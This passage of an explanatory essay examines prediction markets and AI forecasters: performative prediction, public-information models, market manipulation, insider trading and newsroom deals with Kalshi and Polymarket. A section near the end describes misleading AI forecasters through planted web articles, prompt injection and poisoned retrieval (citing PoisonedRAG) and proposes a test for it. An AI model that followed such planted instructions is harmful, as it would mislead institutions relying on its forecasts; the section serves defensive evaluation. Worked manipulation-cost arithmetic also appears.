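If the supervisor has good information of its own, it can still use the price. In this example, an estimate that is always within 10 of the truth is enough to tell a true value of 40 from one of 60. With a much poorer estimate, the model has no consistent prices. Bond and colleagues therefore see market prices as a complement to an institution's own analysis. An agency that cuts its analysts because the market is accurate may no longer be able to interpret the market's prices.

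There is some evidence of this in practice. *Government intervention and information aggregation* (2014) reports that in the weeks before the American government announced support for Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac, Citigroup and General Motors during the financial crisis, trading was largely speculation about what the government would do. Officials who used those prices to judge the companies would have been relying largely on traders' guesses about the officials' own decisions.

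A prediction market can restore this information if it lets traders buy a contract that pays $1 if the supervisor rescues the bank. When the share price is 60, the shares are worth 40 without a rescue if the contract trades near $1, and 60 if it trades near zero. Bond and colleagues prove that this works however little the supervisor knows, provided that everyone can verify whether a rescue took place. They point out that federal funds futures already serve this purpose for monetary policy, and Kalshi's contracts on Federal Reserve decisions could do the same. If Kalshi's traders expect steady unemployment, the economy may be healthy, or it may be weak with the Fed about to cut rates. The prices of contracts on the Fed's next few decisions help distinguish between these cases.

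The proof assumes that traders know the bank's true value and that both markets work well, which are demanding assumptions for thinly traded contracts. It also doesn't justify treating the odds of a rate cut as advice to cut. Promising in advance to act on a price alone doesn't help either. Bond and colleagues show that a supervisor who does this must choose wrongly over a range of values at least as wide as the effect of the rescue, which is 20 in this example. An automatic trigger is therefore most dangerous when the action would change the price that sets it off.

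### Giving a public number too much weight

A forecast can have too much influence even when everybody knows how unreliable it is. *Social Value of Public Information* (Morris and Shin, 2002) models people who want to make the right decision for the state of the economy but also to stay close to what others do. An investor, for example, cares both what a share is really worth and what others will pay for it. Each person has some private information, and everyone sees the same public figure.

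The public figure is a better guide to what others will do, because they have all seen it too. The weight that people give it is

α / (α + (1 − *r*)β)

Here α is the precision of the public figure (one divided by the variance of its error), β is the precision of each person's private information, and *r* is how much people care about matching others, from 0 to 1. If the public and private information are equally precise, each should get a weight of one half, but with *r* at 0.5, the public figure gets two-thirds. If it is three points too high, the average decision will be two points too high instead of 1.5. The public figure's error therefore does more damage than it should, even though everyone in the model is acting sensibly.

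Morris and Shin mention two cases in which statistics seem to have had this kind of influence. Australia switched from monthly to quarterly trade balance figures because noise in the monthly numbers was making financial markets too volatile. In Britain, some people blamed flawed earnings data for needlessly tight credit in 1998. Neither case shows how large the effect was, but both involved official statistics, which are usually more reliable than a new forecast source.

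Many readers took the model as an argument for central banks to say less. Svensson (2006), in a comment also called *Social Value of Public Information*, showed that it mostly supports the opposite. In the model, making the public figure more precise does harm only if

α/β < (2*r* − 1)(1 − *r*)

The right-hand side is never more than one-eighth, so the variance of the public figure's error must be over eight times that of private information. Its typical error must therefore be nearly three times as large. Svensson thinks this is very unlikely for a central bank, which spends far more on analysing the economy than any private firm.

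His argument also covers the best prediction-market forecasts. Kalshi has been about as accurate as professional economists on inflation, so publishing its forecast should be well within the safe range. The argument is weaker for contracts that hardly anyone trades, such as the one on German COVID-19 cases. A hospital director who could see local admissions may well have known more than the contract's price reflected.

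In their reply to Svensson, Morris, Shin and Tong accepted his conclusions but pointed out that publishing a figure at all is a bigger step than improving one. A figure does more good than harm only if it is at least 2*r* − 1 times as precise as private information, where *r* is the weight people put on matching one another. When they care mainly about matching, with *r* at 0.9, the figure must be at least 80% as precise.

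They also considered errors that everyone shares, such as a mistaken conventional wisdom. In their example, a central bank has one source that contains the shared error and another that is independent of it, and can publish either the best combination of the two or only the independent source. If the first source contains twice as much of the shared error as private information does, decisions have an average squared error of 0.39 when the bank publishes the combination and 0.35 when it publishes only the independent source, even though that source is less accurate than the combination. Svensson replied that the bank's source should contain no more of the shared error than anyone else's. In that case, publishing the combination gives an error of 0.20 and is clearly the better choice.

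This disagreement matters for AI forecasters that rely on market prices, as the one in the Financial Times test did. A central bank that published such a forecast would mostly be repeating the public's existing beliefs, including the mistaken ones. A somewhat less accurate source with independent information could be more useful.

Later models support these warnings to different degrees. James and Lawler (2007), in *Optimal Policy Intervention and the Social Value of Public Information*, let the central bank act on its information as well as announce it, and found that this considerably strengthened Morris and Shin's conclusions. Models in which agreement is valuable in itself have led to different conclusions. The value of agreement depends on the setting, so this work does not provide a general rule for publishing forecasts.

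### How action contaminates a track record

When a warning leads people to prevent a disaster, the forecast is scored as a mistake. Suppose an early-warning system repeatedly forecasts an 80% chance of a banking crisis, and this is exactly the risk if nobody acts. Each time, the finance ministry acts and reduces the risk to 20%. The expected Brier score of these warnings is 0.52, about twice as bad as always forecasting 50%. A rival system that always forecasts 20%, and so understates the risk if nobody acts, scores 0.16. By the arithmetic used earlier for comparing two sources, about seven such warnings would be enough to make the rival look convincingly better.

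If the ministry switches to the rival, it will see forecasts of 20% and do nothing. The risk will then be 80%, and the rival will score 0.52, so each source scores badly when the ministry relies on it.

*Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (2020) gives epidemics as an example of forecasts affecting what they predict, since a frightening forecast can lead to drastic measures that make it look wrong afterwards. This may partly explain why the COVID-19 Forecast Hub's combined forecast predicted too many deaths as waves shrank. But a forecaster who assumed that each wave would continue would make the same error, and the scores can't distinguish between the two explanations.

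The problem gets worse if developers retrain a model on the results. The data will show that danger signs were usually followed by a quiet period, because officials had acted on them, and the model may learn that the signs are harmless. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of research on performative prediction, warns that acting on a model's predictions can degrade its performance in this way. Self-fulfilling forecasts instead make a model look more accurate than it is. For example, when a lender charges customers more because its model rates them as risky, more of them will default.

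The simplest way to keep a forecast fair to score is to forecast something that the response cannot change. The flood forecasts in Bangladesh triggered the release of money for aid, but the aid did not affect the river's level, so the forecasts can still be scored fairly. A forecast of how many families would lose their belongings would be harder to score, because the aid could change that number. Likewise, an evacuation changes the number of deaths in a hurricane but not the hurricane's track.

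For banking crises or wars, there may be no such quantity. An institution can then ask for the probability "if we take no new measures" and keep a record of the measures it takes. It can test these forecasts directly only when it took no new measures. Those will mostly be the occasions that looked least dangerous, so a good score on them is weak evidence that serious warnings are reliable.

Records on interest rates have a different bias, because the Fed tries hard to make its decisions predictable. In a 2004 speech that Morris and colleagues quote, Ben Bernanke said that more open communication makes investors' expectations of interest rates more likely to match those of policymakers. Policymakers may also be reluctant to surprise markets, in which case a high probability of a cut would itself make a cut more likely. Kalshi's perfect record on the eve of Fed meetings therefore partly reflects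 how clearly the Fed communicates, and perhaps its reluctance to surprise markets. That record is poor evidence that the same traders can predict a war that its planners are trying to keep secret.

Central banks look to markets for information about the economy, but Morris and colleagues warn that the more successfully a central bank has shaped traders' beliefs, the more it "will see merely its own reflection". After a speech by a Fed governor, futures prices, Kalshi prices and AI forecasts may all move together without adding any information beyond the speech.

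### A record from before anyone was watching

Most of the evidence on new forecast sources comes from a time when few officials used them. Parallel running has the same limitation because it tests a forecast while no decision depends on it. If the supervisor privately tracked forecasts for the bank in the earlier example for ten years, it would find that forecasts of 10% were perfectly calibrated, but publishing one would raise the true risk to 18%.

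Publicity also changes what traders do and gives people more reason to manipulate the price. Once traders believe that officials react to an inflation contract, its price will include their guess about that reaction. A source's record from before an institution began to rely on it is still good evidence of skill, but the institution should score later forecasts separately, because they are a test of something different.

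Nobody can say in general how much a forecast will change the outcome. *When Predictions Shape Reality* holds that performative predictions occur whenever a model's prediction concerns people, but this is too broad to help an institution, since a forecast nobody reads affects no one. Another review, *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), describes the field as a search for algorithms that work well on the data they bring about, which is different from measuring how much a published probability changes a bank run or an election.

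It is difficult to measure how forecasts affect decisions, partly because expected decisions also affect forecasts. Bond and colleagues warn that when officials respond to a price that already includes their expected response, the price and the response can appear only weakly related even if each strongly affects the other. Kalshi's odds visibly move after Fed governors speak, but it is much harder to tell whether the odds affect the committee's decision.

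An institution could measure how its forecast affects outcomes by publishing it in some randomly chosen months, withholding it in others, and comparing the results. It would need about 400 independent outcomes to detect a change of ten percentage points in the chance of an event. A central bank has only one economy to experiment on, so collecting that many would take 33 years of monthly forecasts. A health ministry that forecasts bed shortages in 400 districts could in principle do it in one winter by publishing in half of them, although neighbouring districts would share the same flu and some of the same news.

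## Can someone move the forecast on purpose?

Yes, and moving the price of a thinly traded contract may cost only a few dollars. Politicians used to bet on themselves to look more likely to win, as Rasooly and Rozzi (2025) recount in *How manipulable are prediction markets?* Today a changed price can reach a much larger audience. Since November 2025, Polymarket and Kalshi have signed deals to include their prices in coverage by CNN, CNBC, Dow Jones and others, according to CJR's *The Problem with Binding News and Prediction Markets* (2026).

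### When pushing a price pays

Suppose an event has a true chance *p*. To raise the price and keep it there, a manipulator has to buy *q* contracts at an average price *a*. Each contract is worth *p* dollars on average, so the expected loss is *q*(*a* − *p*). If the changed headline or policy is worth *V* to the manipulator, the scheme pays when

*V* > *q*(*a* − *p*)

Suppose a contract pays $1 if a government drops a planned tariff. It trades at 30 cents, and the true chance is 30%. A lobbyist buys 10,000 contracts at an average of 35 cents, pushing the price to 40 cents. The lobbyist spends $3,500 on contracts with an expected payout of $3,000, so the expected loss is only $500.

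The lobbyist has wasted the $500 if nobody looks at the price. But if a business channel reports that the odds of a retreat have jumped to 40%, and the report is worth $20,000 to the lobbyist, the coverage makes the manipulation profitable without raising its cost.

The cost rises only if other traders notice and sell. If they sell 200,000 contracts, the lobbyist would have to buy them all to hold the price at 40 cents, at an expected loss of another $20,000, and the scheme would no longer be profitable. How hard a price is to manipulate therefore depends on how much money other traders are ready to bet against a wrong price. Past trading volume is only a rough measure of that amount.

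### Why manipulators might improve a price

Hanson and Oprea (2009), in *A Manipulator Can Aid Prediction Market Accuracy*, argue that the manipulator's losses attract the traders who correct the price. They start from a standard model in finance, in which one trader knows more than the rest, some people trade at random, and the price responds to the total of all orders. In the simplest version, the informed trader's expected profit is

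½ × σ × *s*

where σ is the typical size of the random orders and *s* is the typical error in the starting price. If σ is 1,000 contracts and *s* is 10 cents, the profit is $50, and nobody would do $300 worth of research to earn it. Now add a manipulator whose aims the others can't predict. Those orders also have nothing to do with the truth, so they work like random ones. If they raise σ to 10,000, the profit becomes $500 and the research is worth doing.

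In this model, the extra noise doesn't by itself make the forecast less accurate, because the informed trader can hide larger orders in it and trades proportionally more. A predictable push doesn't make it less accurate either, because if everyone knows that a campaign will try to add five points, they subtract five points.

The result assumes that traders suspect a manipulator may be present and care only about expected profit. Hanson and Oprea (2004) state the second assumption in an early draft, *Manipulators Increase Information Market Accuracy*, but real traders run out of money or nerve. In *Rah Price Manipulators*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson adds that nearly anyone must be able to take part. The truth must also be available to someone who pays for research, which is doubtful for a secret military plan. And the theory is about average accuracy, so an editor could still broadcast a false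 price at noon that traders correct by three o'clock.

### What happened when researchers placed random bets

Laboratory experiments mostly support the theory. In Oprea, Porter and colleagues' *Can Manipulators Mislead Prediction Market Observers?*, some traders had a stake in what outside observers would conclude from the price. These traders tried to mislead the observers but did not make the observers' forecasts less accurate. But laboratory markets are very artificial. They usually consist of a few groups of students trading on something like the number of balls in an urn.

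Field experiments have given conflicting answers. In an experiment published in 1998, the economist Colin Camerer placed large bets on random horses at racetracks and cancelled them about 12 minutes later. The bets' effect on the odds disappeared within about 20 minutes.

Rasooly and Rozzi ran a much larger test on Manifold, a site where people bet with play money that they could convert into donations to charity. In each of 817 markets, they randomly pushed the price up by five percentage points, pushed it down by five, or left it alone. Then they tracked how long the difference lasted.

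| Time after the bets | Gap between markets pushed up and markets pushed down |
|---|---|
| Immediately | 10 points |
| 1 week | 7.5 points |
| 30 days | 6.9 points |
| 60 days | 5.6 points |

When two economists moved prices at random on Manifold, more than half the effect remained after two months. One reason is that traders learn from prices. Someone who sees a contract at 55% may assume that others know something and leave it alone. In Rasooly and Rozzi's simulations, traders who did not treat the price as evidence undid about 40% of a five-point push, while those who fully believed it undid none. Manifold's traders also had no reason to expect the experiment, whereas traders in Hanson and Oprea's model expect a manipulator.

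These markets were tiny, with 27 traders on average, and the experiment left out any market that would have cost more than about $2 to move by five points. Prices recovered faster in more active markets. Within a week, traders undid 33% of the push in markets with more traders than the median and 17% in the others. They undid 47% where the same question was also on Metaculus and 23% elsewhere, although this difference could be due to chance (*p* = 0.096).

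Rasooly and Rozzi repeated the test on 110 markets that used a currency people could exchange for dollars. Moving a price by four points took an average bet of $15.72, and the effect was still visible six days later. The expected loss was far smaller. If a contract starts at a correct price of 50 cents, $15.72 buys about 30 contracts at 52 cents, and the bettor can expect to lose about 60 cents.

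This evidence is a better guide to contracts with few traders and no rival forecast, which are common on health and climate questions. It doesn't show that anyone could shift Kalshi's price on a Federal Reserve decision so cheaply. Small pushes may also last longer than large ones because they look plausible. A move from 48% to 53% would hardly surprise a trader, but a newspaper could then report that the event had become more likely than not.

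### Two very large bettors

The best-studied real case is from the 2012 presidential election. Rothschild and Sethi (2015), in *Trading Strategies and Market Microstructure*, examined every transaction in the main presidential market on Intrade, a now-closed exchange. PBS reports that one trader placed a third of all the money bet on Mitt Romney during the study period and lost almost $4 million.

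That is a lot of money to spend on making a campaign look slightly better, though it is little compared with what presidential campaigns spend on advertising. Rothschild and Sethi considered two innocent explanations: the trader may have believed that Romney was underpriced, or may have been hedging a position held elsewhere. Business Insider reported that they leaned towards manipulation but reached no definite conclusion. In their abstract, they go further and call the trading a "modestly successful" attempt at manipulation, but add that the market's forecasts were still very accurate.

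In October 2024, four Polymarket accounts bet about $30 million on Donald Trump to win the presidential election, and his odds on the site rose well above his standing in the polls. Many people suspected another attempt to make a candidate look stronger. Polymarket said the accounts belonged to a French trader with a background in finance, and that it had found no evidence of manipulation. The trader, who won tens of millions of dollars, told the Wall Street Journal that he only wanted to make money and had commissioned polls asking people how they expected their neighbours to vote.

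His win does not prove that his bets were well informed, just as the Romney trader's loss does not prove manipulation. During the betting, both cases would have looked much the same to a newsroom, with one very rich person betting on one candidate. Even with the complete trading record, researchers are still uncertain of the Romney trader's aim.

### Tampering with the result

A bettor can also try to change what settles the contract. Someone who holds *q* contracts that each pay $1, and raises the chance of a payout by *d*, gains *qd* dollars on average. A large, busy market makes this kind of tampering *more* rewarding because it lets people place bigger bets without moving the price.

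On 10 March 2026, Emanuel Fabian, military correspondent for the Times of Israel, reported that an Iranian missile had hit open ground near the city of Beit Shemesh. People had bet more than $14 million on Polymarket on whether Iran would strike Israel that day, and the contract's rules did not count an intercepted missile as a strike. Those who had bet "no" wanted him to write that Israel had intercepted the missile.

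Fabian (2026) reports in *Gamblers trying to win a bet on Polymarket* that someone then circulated a fake email in which he seemed to agree to a correction, and that a bettor offered another journalist part of the winnings for persuading him to change his report. He also reports death threats from someone who said the report would cost them $900,000. The Washington Post reviewed one of the messages, according to its article *A journalist reported a missile strike. Then came the death threats* (2026). Fabian did not change his report. Polymarket condemned the threats and said it had banned the accounts involved, and Israeli police opened an investigation.

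A month later, people suspected tampering with a temperature sensor at Charles de Gaulle airport that was used to settle Polymarket contracts on the daily temperature in Paris. After the sensor recorded unusual jumps, the French weather service inspected it and filed a complaint with the airport police. Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026) reports that betting on those contracts was more than double the usual amount. NPR (2026) reports that a trader deleted their account after local meteorologists ruled out a natural cause. People online suggested that someone had used a lighter or a hairdryer, but as of April investigators had not established what happened.

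If somebody did heat the sensor, the price may have forecast the contract's payout well but the weather badly. The tampering would also have improved the market's track record, since a price that rises because someone plans to fake the result is scored as a good prediction.

### Should insiders be allowed to trade?

An insider's bet moves the price towards the truth, which is what users of a forecast want. CJR reports that Polymarket's founder, Shayne Coplan, has suggested insider trading could be a public good because it brings information out sooner.

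The most prominent case shows the limits of that argument. In April 2026 the US Justice Department charged Gannon Ken Van Dyke, a soldier who took part in the raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. The Justice Department's *U.S. Soldier Charged With Using Classified Information To Profit* alleges that he bet about $33,034 on Polymarket and profited by about $409,881. Axios' *U.S. soldier arrested for allegedly betting on Maduro raid* (2026) reports that this was the first time the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American prediction markets, had brought insider-trading charges over event contracts. ABC News' *Soldier charged over Polymarket trades seeks dismissal* (2026) reports that Van Dyke asked the court to dismiss the indictment and that prosecutors opposed his request in August. These are still allegations, and his trial was due to open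 on 7 December 2026.

By those figures, he paid about 7.5 cents for each dollar he collected. The price at the time suggested that a raid was unlikely, even though a man who allegedly knew about it was buying. An insider who wants a profit has good reason to trade quietly so that the price stays low.

If the price had jumped, it could have warned Maduro. A foreign ministry would like a market price to reveal a rival's secrets, but not its own. Insiders also drive other traders away, because they don't want to bet against someone who has seen the plan. That leaves a thinner market, which is cheaper to manipulate.

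The worst danger is that an official might cause an event in order to win a bet on it. Someone who buys 100,000 contracts at 5 cents pays $5,000 and collects $100,000 if the event happens. The campaign group Public Citizen (2026) told the CFTC that officials with inside information could easily abuse contracts on war and assassination. The risk is greatest for small decisions that one person can make alone, such as the date of an announcement.

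Insiders also make a track record harder to interpret. Fabian writes that in February 2026 Israeli prosecutors charged a reservist and a civilian with using classified information to bet before the June 2025 war with Iran. If the charges are true, some of the market's apparent foresight about that war came from a leak, and a ministry can't count on a similar leak before the next war.

### The rules in late 2026

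American commodities law is more permissive about inside information than the law on shares. The main anti-fraud provision, CFTC Rule 180.1, does not forbid trading on secret information as such. *Prediction Markets and Market Misconduct* (Levin, Deegan and colleagues, 2026) explains that such trading is generally unlawful only if the trader obtained or used the information deceptively, in breach of a duty to its source. A company that bets using its own research is therefore usually acting legally. A soldier who has signed a secrecy agreement is in a very different position. Prosecutors have also charged Van Dyke with misusing confidential government information.

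Whether this law covers the contracts he bought is still in dispute. *Van Dyke Polymarket Trial Set to Open Over Maduro Capture Bets* (Tupikova, 2026) reports that the court left for trial whether they are "swaps", a kind of derivative that the law covers.

Exchanges can ban conduct that the law allows. Kalshi and Polymarket both introduced new rules against insider trading in March 2026. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) notes that the CFTC had issued an enforcement advisory in February, after an exchange closed two cases against its own members.

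Several stricter or clearer rules were on their way in early December but did not yet apply:

- From 29 January 2027, exchanges must collect data on traders' identities, according to Tupikova (2026), in *CFTC Finalises Event Contract Data Reporting Rule*. This should make it easier to discover that one person is behind several accounts.
- On 4 December the CFTC approved a rule on contracts about war, terrorism, assassination, gaming and crime. It will review whether such contracts are against the public interest instead of banning them all automatically, and the rule takes effect 60 days after official publication (Gayed (2026), in *The CFTC Just Wrote the Prediction-Market Rulebook*, describes the details).
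- On 19 November the Senate passed the DEATH BETS Act, which would ban contracts on war, US military operations, terrorism, assassination and individual deaths. Grigera Naón (2026), in *Senate passes first-ever prediction market bill as Democrats turn up heat*, reports that no earlier bill on these markets had passed either chamber. It is not yet law.

France ordered internet providers to block Polymarket in July 2026, and people who share its odds risk a fine of €100,000, according to Lellouche's *En bloquant Polymarket, les autorités françaises censurent une source d'information* (2026). A newsroom with French readers may therefore need legal advice before it publishes those odds.

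### Planted information and AI forecasters

A manipulator can mislead an AI forecaster without placing a losing bet. Most of these systems search the web, so the manipulator can publish false articles where the systems are likely to find them. A web page can also contain hidden instructions to the model, which is called prompt injection. Traders can profit by correcting a false price in a market, but no one earns money by correcting an AI forecaster unless its operator pays them to check it.

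A few planted web pages could in principle change an AI forecast a lot. Suppose a system gives an event a 20% chance, or odds of 1 to 4. It then finds a report that it judges four times as likely to appear if the event is coming as if it is not. The odds rise to 1 to 1, or 50%. If it finds a second version of the story and treats it as independent evidence, the odds rise to 4 to 1, or 80%. Running ten copies of the model offers little protection if they all find the same pages.

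Most of the available evidence is about factual questions. In a 2024 experiment called PoisonedRAG, researchers added five false texts per question to a database of millions of documents, and language models that searched it gave the planted answer about 90% of the time. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, found that ten leading chatbots repeated false claims from a pro-Russian network of websites about a third of the time. Developers have since replaced those models, and a system that weighs many sources before giving a probability may be harder to manipulate. Neither test measured how far a planted story would move a forecast.

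Someone may also be able to move an AI forecast through market prices, because some AI forecasters rely on them, as the one in the Financial Times test did. If such a system uses the price of a thinly traded contract, someone who pushes that price may move the AI forecast too. An institution that follows both the market and the AI may then take their agreement as confirmation.

The fabricated email in Fabian's case could have misled an AI forecaster in the same way. Bettors posted it on X, where a system searching for news of the missile might have found it and concluded that a respected correspondent had withdrawn his report.

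An institution can measure this weakness without waiting for outcomes. It can run the same question twice on the same saved search results, adding one false article the second time, and compare the two probabilities.

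## What should a newsroom check before it shows a market price or an AI forecast?

Before showing a forecast, a newsroom should check exactly what event the forecast covers, how much money or evidence is behind it, how similar forecasts have turned out, and whether the newsroom profits from showing it. Profit has become a pressing concern since November 2025, when large American news organisations began making deals with the exchanges whose prices they report.

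### The deals

| Outlet | Exchange | Date | What the audience sees | Money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo Finance | Polymarket | November 2025 | Market prices on its platform | Not public |
| CNN | Kalshi | December 2025 | A live ticker and regular segments by its chief data analyst | CNN pays nothing for the data, and Kalshi reportedly pays CNN |
| CNBC | Kalshi | December 2025 | Articles, on-air graphics and a web page of selected markets | Kalshi reportedly pays CNBC, which also has a minority stake in Kalshi |
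| Dow Jones (Wall Street Journal, Barron's) | Polymarket | January 2026 | Prices in stories, charts and graphics | Not public |
| Fox News | Kalshi | By April 2026 | Prices in its coverage | A "sponsored integration" |
| CBS News | Kalshi | 30 September 2026 | Prices beside its own polls | Kalshi is a sponsor |

Most of the terms of these deals are secret. In Axios' *CNN strikes prediction data partnership with Kalshi*, Kalshi's chief executive, Tarek Mansour, said that CNN would not pay for the data. An unnamed source in TheWrap's *Inside Media's Risky Bet on Explosive Prediction Markets* said that Kalshi pays both CNN and CNBC. CNBC describes its deal as covering advertising and "customer acquisition". *How Kalshi infects the news* (Rupar and Legum, 2026) says this means that Kalshi pays CNBC each time a viewer becomes a customer. CBS has been more open, at least in writing, as the video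 description of CBS News' *The hottest midterm races on Kalshi* (2026) states that Kalshi is sponsoring the use of its data in the network's election coverage.

Lists of these deals often include Kalshi's deal with the Associated Press (AP), in which AP is the supplier. Kalshi announced that AP would provide it with vote counts and race calls for the 2026 elections. AP sells the same data to thousands of newsrooms, and the deal doesn't commit AP to publishing any odds.

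At least one outlet, the New York Times' sports publication The Athletic, decided against a partnership in October 2026, though Front Office Sports (2026) reported that The Athletic was still discussing advertising with Kalshi.

### Another data point

The outlets make a fairly modest case for showing market prices. CNBC's editor-in-chief, David Cho, told TheWrap that a price is "not the definitive word" but is useful on subjects that have no other numbers. Pollsters can't usefully ask the public who will next chair the Federal Reserve, for example, but traders will put a price on it. Prices also respond faster than polls. Joe Biden's odds on Polymarket fell during his debate with Donald Trump in June 2024, well before any pollster could have finished a survey. CNN and Dow Jones describe the prices as an addition to polls, not a replacement.

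Critics in the Columbia Journalism Review think this understates the problems. Its article *A Bet Is Not a Poll* (2026) points out that polls come with a margin of error, while a market gives a single number and nobody can check why traders settled on it. Nathaniel Rakich, a former FiveThirtyEight editor, adds that the number is the conventional wisdom of "the type of people who put bets on elections", who are not a representative sample.

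The complaint about the margin of error is only partly right. A poll's margin of error describes the uncertainty in a measurement of opinion, whereas readers can already see from a probability of 72% that the event may well not happen. But they can't see from that number alone how firm the price is. An outlet can show this by adding the amount traded and the spread, which is the gap between the highest price buyers are offering and the lowest price sellers will accept.

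Whether a market price needs to represent the public depends on what the outlet uses it for. Subramaniam Vincent, who directs journalism ethics at Santa Clara University's Markkula Center, objects to CNN's use of the word "chance". In *The Media Needs to Dig Deeper Into the Value Claims*, he argues that a price is a "wealth-weighted" belief, because someone who bets $10,000 moves it more than someone who bets $10. That is true, but a price can be accurate without representing the public. If a market is well calibrated, "a 60% chance" is a fair description of a 60-cent price no matter who placed the bets, and Kalshi's prices are reasonably well calibrated except for cheap contracts. Vincent's objection is much stronger when an outlet presents a price as a measure of public opinion, which it isn't.

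The critics in CJR also worry about what the exchanges get from these deals. Several American states are trying to regulate the exchanges as gambling businesses, but the exchanges would rather be regulated by the federal agency that oversees financial derivatives. CJR argues that contracts on politics and economics help the exchanges look like financial markets, and that appearing on the news gives them credibility. Even an outlet that shows only accurate prices may therefore be helping its partner in a legal dispute that its reporters have to cover.

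Some critics would object to publishing market prices even if they were perfectly accurate. *We Need to Kick Prediction Market Betting Out of Journalism* (Reiss, 2026) argues that odds crowd out coverage of what candidates would do in office. Reiss cites a Wall Street Journal story of 30 March 2026 that reported Polymarket bettors saw a more than 70% chance of US forces entering Iran within a month. He says the story contained only the odds and a link to Polymarket.

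### When the outlet profits from the number

An outlet that owns part of an exchange gains when the exchange becomes more valuable, and one that earns a fee for each new customer gains when its viewers start betting. Both have a reason to show prices often, favour dramatic moves, and say little about how few people are trading. Polls create less of a conflict because the outlet usually pays for them and viewers can't bet on them.

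Rupar and Legum counted 58 CNBC articles between December 2025 and early July 2026 that did little more than report a Kalshi price. They also found at least 22 pieces about Kalshi or its industry that did not mention CNBC's financial interest. A CNBC host told a candidate for governor of California on air that he had a 9.5% chance on Kalshi, while the screen showed a code that viewers could scan to reach Kalshi, and nobody mentioned CNBC's deal with the company.

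Rupar and Legum counted at least 115 CNN segments featuring Kalshi's odds. In January 2026, the network's data analyst, Harry Enten, reported that the implied probability of the United States buying part of Greenland had risen from 12% to 36% in under a week. He said this showed that people "putting their money where their mouth is" were taking the idea seriously. His co-host said of a related contract that "a lot of people made bets", but Kalshi does not publish how many people bet.

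CNN says that it discloses its partnership with Kalshi in stories about the industry. But Columbia Journalism Review's *Odds and Ends* (2026) describes a case in which Enten credited Kalshi for its odds on the midterms without mentioning the deal.

Rupar and Legum are critics of the networks, and we can't tell from their counts how CNN and CNBC would have covered Kalshi without a deal. We would need to compare them with similar outlets that have no such deal. Whether or not the deals changed the coverage, the undisclosed cases are a problem because viewers can't take into account a conflict of interest they don't know about.

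Exclusive deals can also keep useful information from audiences. CNN has agreed not to work with any other prediction-market data provider, so its viewers may not learn when Polymarket's price differs from Kalshi's by ten points. Tofel, who has written ethics codes for newsrooms, warns in *Rules of the Road for Newsrooms Grappling With Prediction Markets* that a deal might also discourage an outlet from investigating insider trading on its partner's platform. He thinks determined editors can manage these risks. He would require every outlet with a deal to tell its audience how the outlet benefits, for example from increased betting.

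A newsroom also needs to independently check a partner's claims about its own record. The day after the 2026 midterms, Kalshi's Mansour wrote that the crowd had beaten the "elites". The election forecaster Nate Silver replied, "Give me a break." *Kalshi's Curious Credit Grab* (LoGiurato, 2026) reports that other forecasters said Kalshi was selling a track record that largely belonged to others. The final forecasts support Silver, since his model and one other gave the Democrats better odds in both chambers than Kalshi did.

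### What people take from a probability

A percentage beside a candidate's name can mean a share of the vote or a chance of winning, and the two can be very different. In the earlier example, a candidate expected to get 52% of the vote had an 84% chance of winning.

In *Projecting Confidence* (2020), the political scientists Sean Westwood, Solomon Messing and Yphtach Lelkes found that people who saw a candidate's probability of winning were more certain of the result than those who saw a projected vote share. Many people confused the two numbers. In a game where voting cost money, people were also less willing to vote when the probabilities were lopsided.

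There are good reasons not to draw strong conclusions from this. Greater certainty is sometimes justified. If the leader really has an 84% chance, a vote share of 52% to 48% misleads a reader who concludes from it that the race is a toss-up. Real voters also differ from players in a game, because many vote out of duty or care about other contests on the same ballot. The study found that people who expected a decisive result in the 2016 election were less likely to report voting, but those people may have differed from others in other ways. American turnout in 2020 was the highest in over a century even though forecasts were widespread, so if forecasts discouraged some voters, other influences were much stronger.

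Later work suggests that forecasts have little effect on voting but that the choice of display matters. In *Swaying the Public?* (2023), Fumeng Yang and colleagues showed 1,327 people forecasts of the 2022 governors' races in one of four visual designs. The forecasts heightened people's emotions and increased their trust, but only slightly changed their intention to take part in the election. A pair of interval charts had the strongest effects overall, while a chart made of dots, each standing for an equally likely outcome, had the most positive effect on trust after the election. The designs also affected supporters of the two parties differently, so a newsroom can't assume that any chart is neutral.

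These experiments used statistical forecasts, and viewers may find betting prices harder to interpret. *Most Americans oppose election betting* (Sataua, 2026) cites a March 2026 poll in which only 21% of Americans said they were very or somewhat familiar with prediction markets. CNN ran Kalshi's odds along the bottom of the screen while Enten discussed poll results, so viewers could easily mistake one for the other. CBS distinguished the two more clearly. *CBS Touts Integration of Kalshi, Their “Prediction Market Sponsor,” Into Election Coverage* (Zhang, 2026) reports that the network labelled its graphic "Kalshi prediction market odds", and that its head of polling explained that polls let people express how they feel while markets show what traders think will happen.

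Rakich says that people who see a 70% chance "round that up to a hundred". Journalists do this too. Before Spencer Pratt's surprise defeat in the Los Angeles mayoral race, CNBC reported in a headline that traders said he and Karen Bass "will advance", although the market price implied a one-in-four chance that Pratt would be eliminated. Newsrooms can help prevent this mistake by also stating the chance that the likely outcome won't happen.

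A widely shown price might also influence the race. In February 2025, Kalshi gave Zohran Mamdani an 8% chance of becoming mayor of New York. Adam Johnson of the Real News Network asks what would have happened to his campaign if CNN had made that number central to its coverage. CNN had no deal with Kalshi at the time, so Mamdani's win doesn't show how such coverage would have affected his campaign.

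### What the written rules require

Most newsroom rules on prediction markets are about staff who bet. ProPublica, an American investigative newsroom, forbids all employees to bet on news events, even events they don't cover. It allows most sports betting and small office pools. NPR bars editorial staff from betting on anything it might cover and on anything it controls, such as who will perform in its concert series. The New York Times' standards editor has told staff that betting on news events breaks the paper's ethical rules.

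Outlets that have deals with prediction markets also restrict betting by their staff. CNN bans all employees from prediction markets, according to *Betting on the news raises ethical questions for journalists*, a Verge article reposted by Digitpatrox. Dow Jones is less strict, barring news staff and members of their households from betting on subjects the staff cover.

These rules address a real danger, because reporters often know things before the public does. But they would not stop an outlet from showing a $500 market on the evening news without explanation. They also treat a reporter's small bet as a threat to trust, even though some of the same companies have a much larger financial interest in the exchanges.

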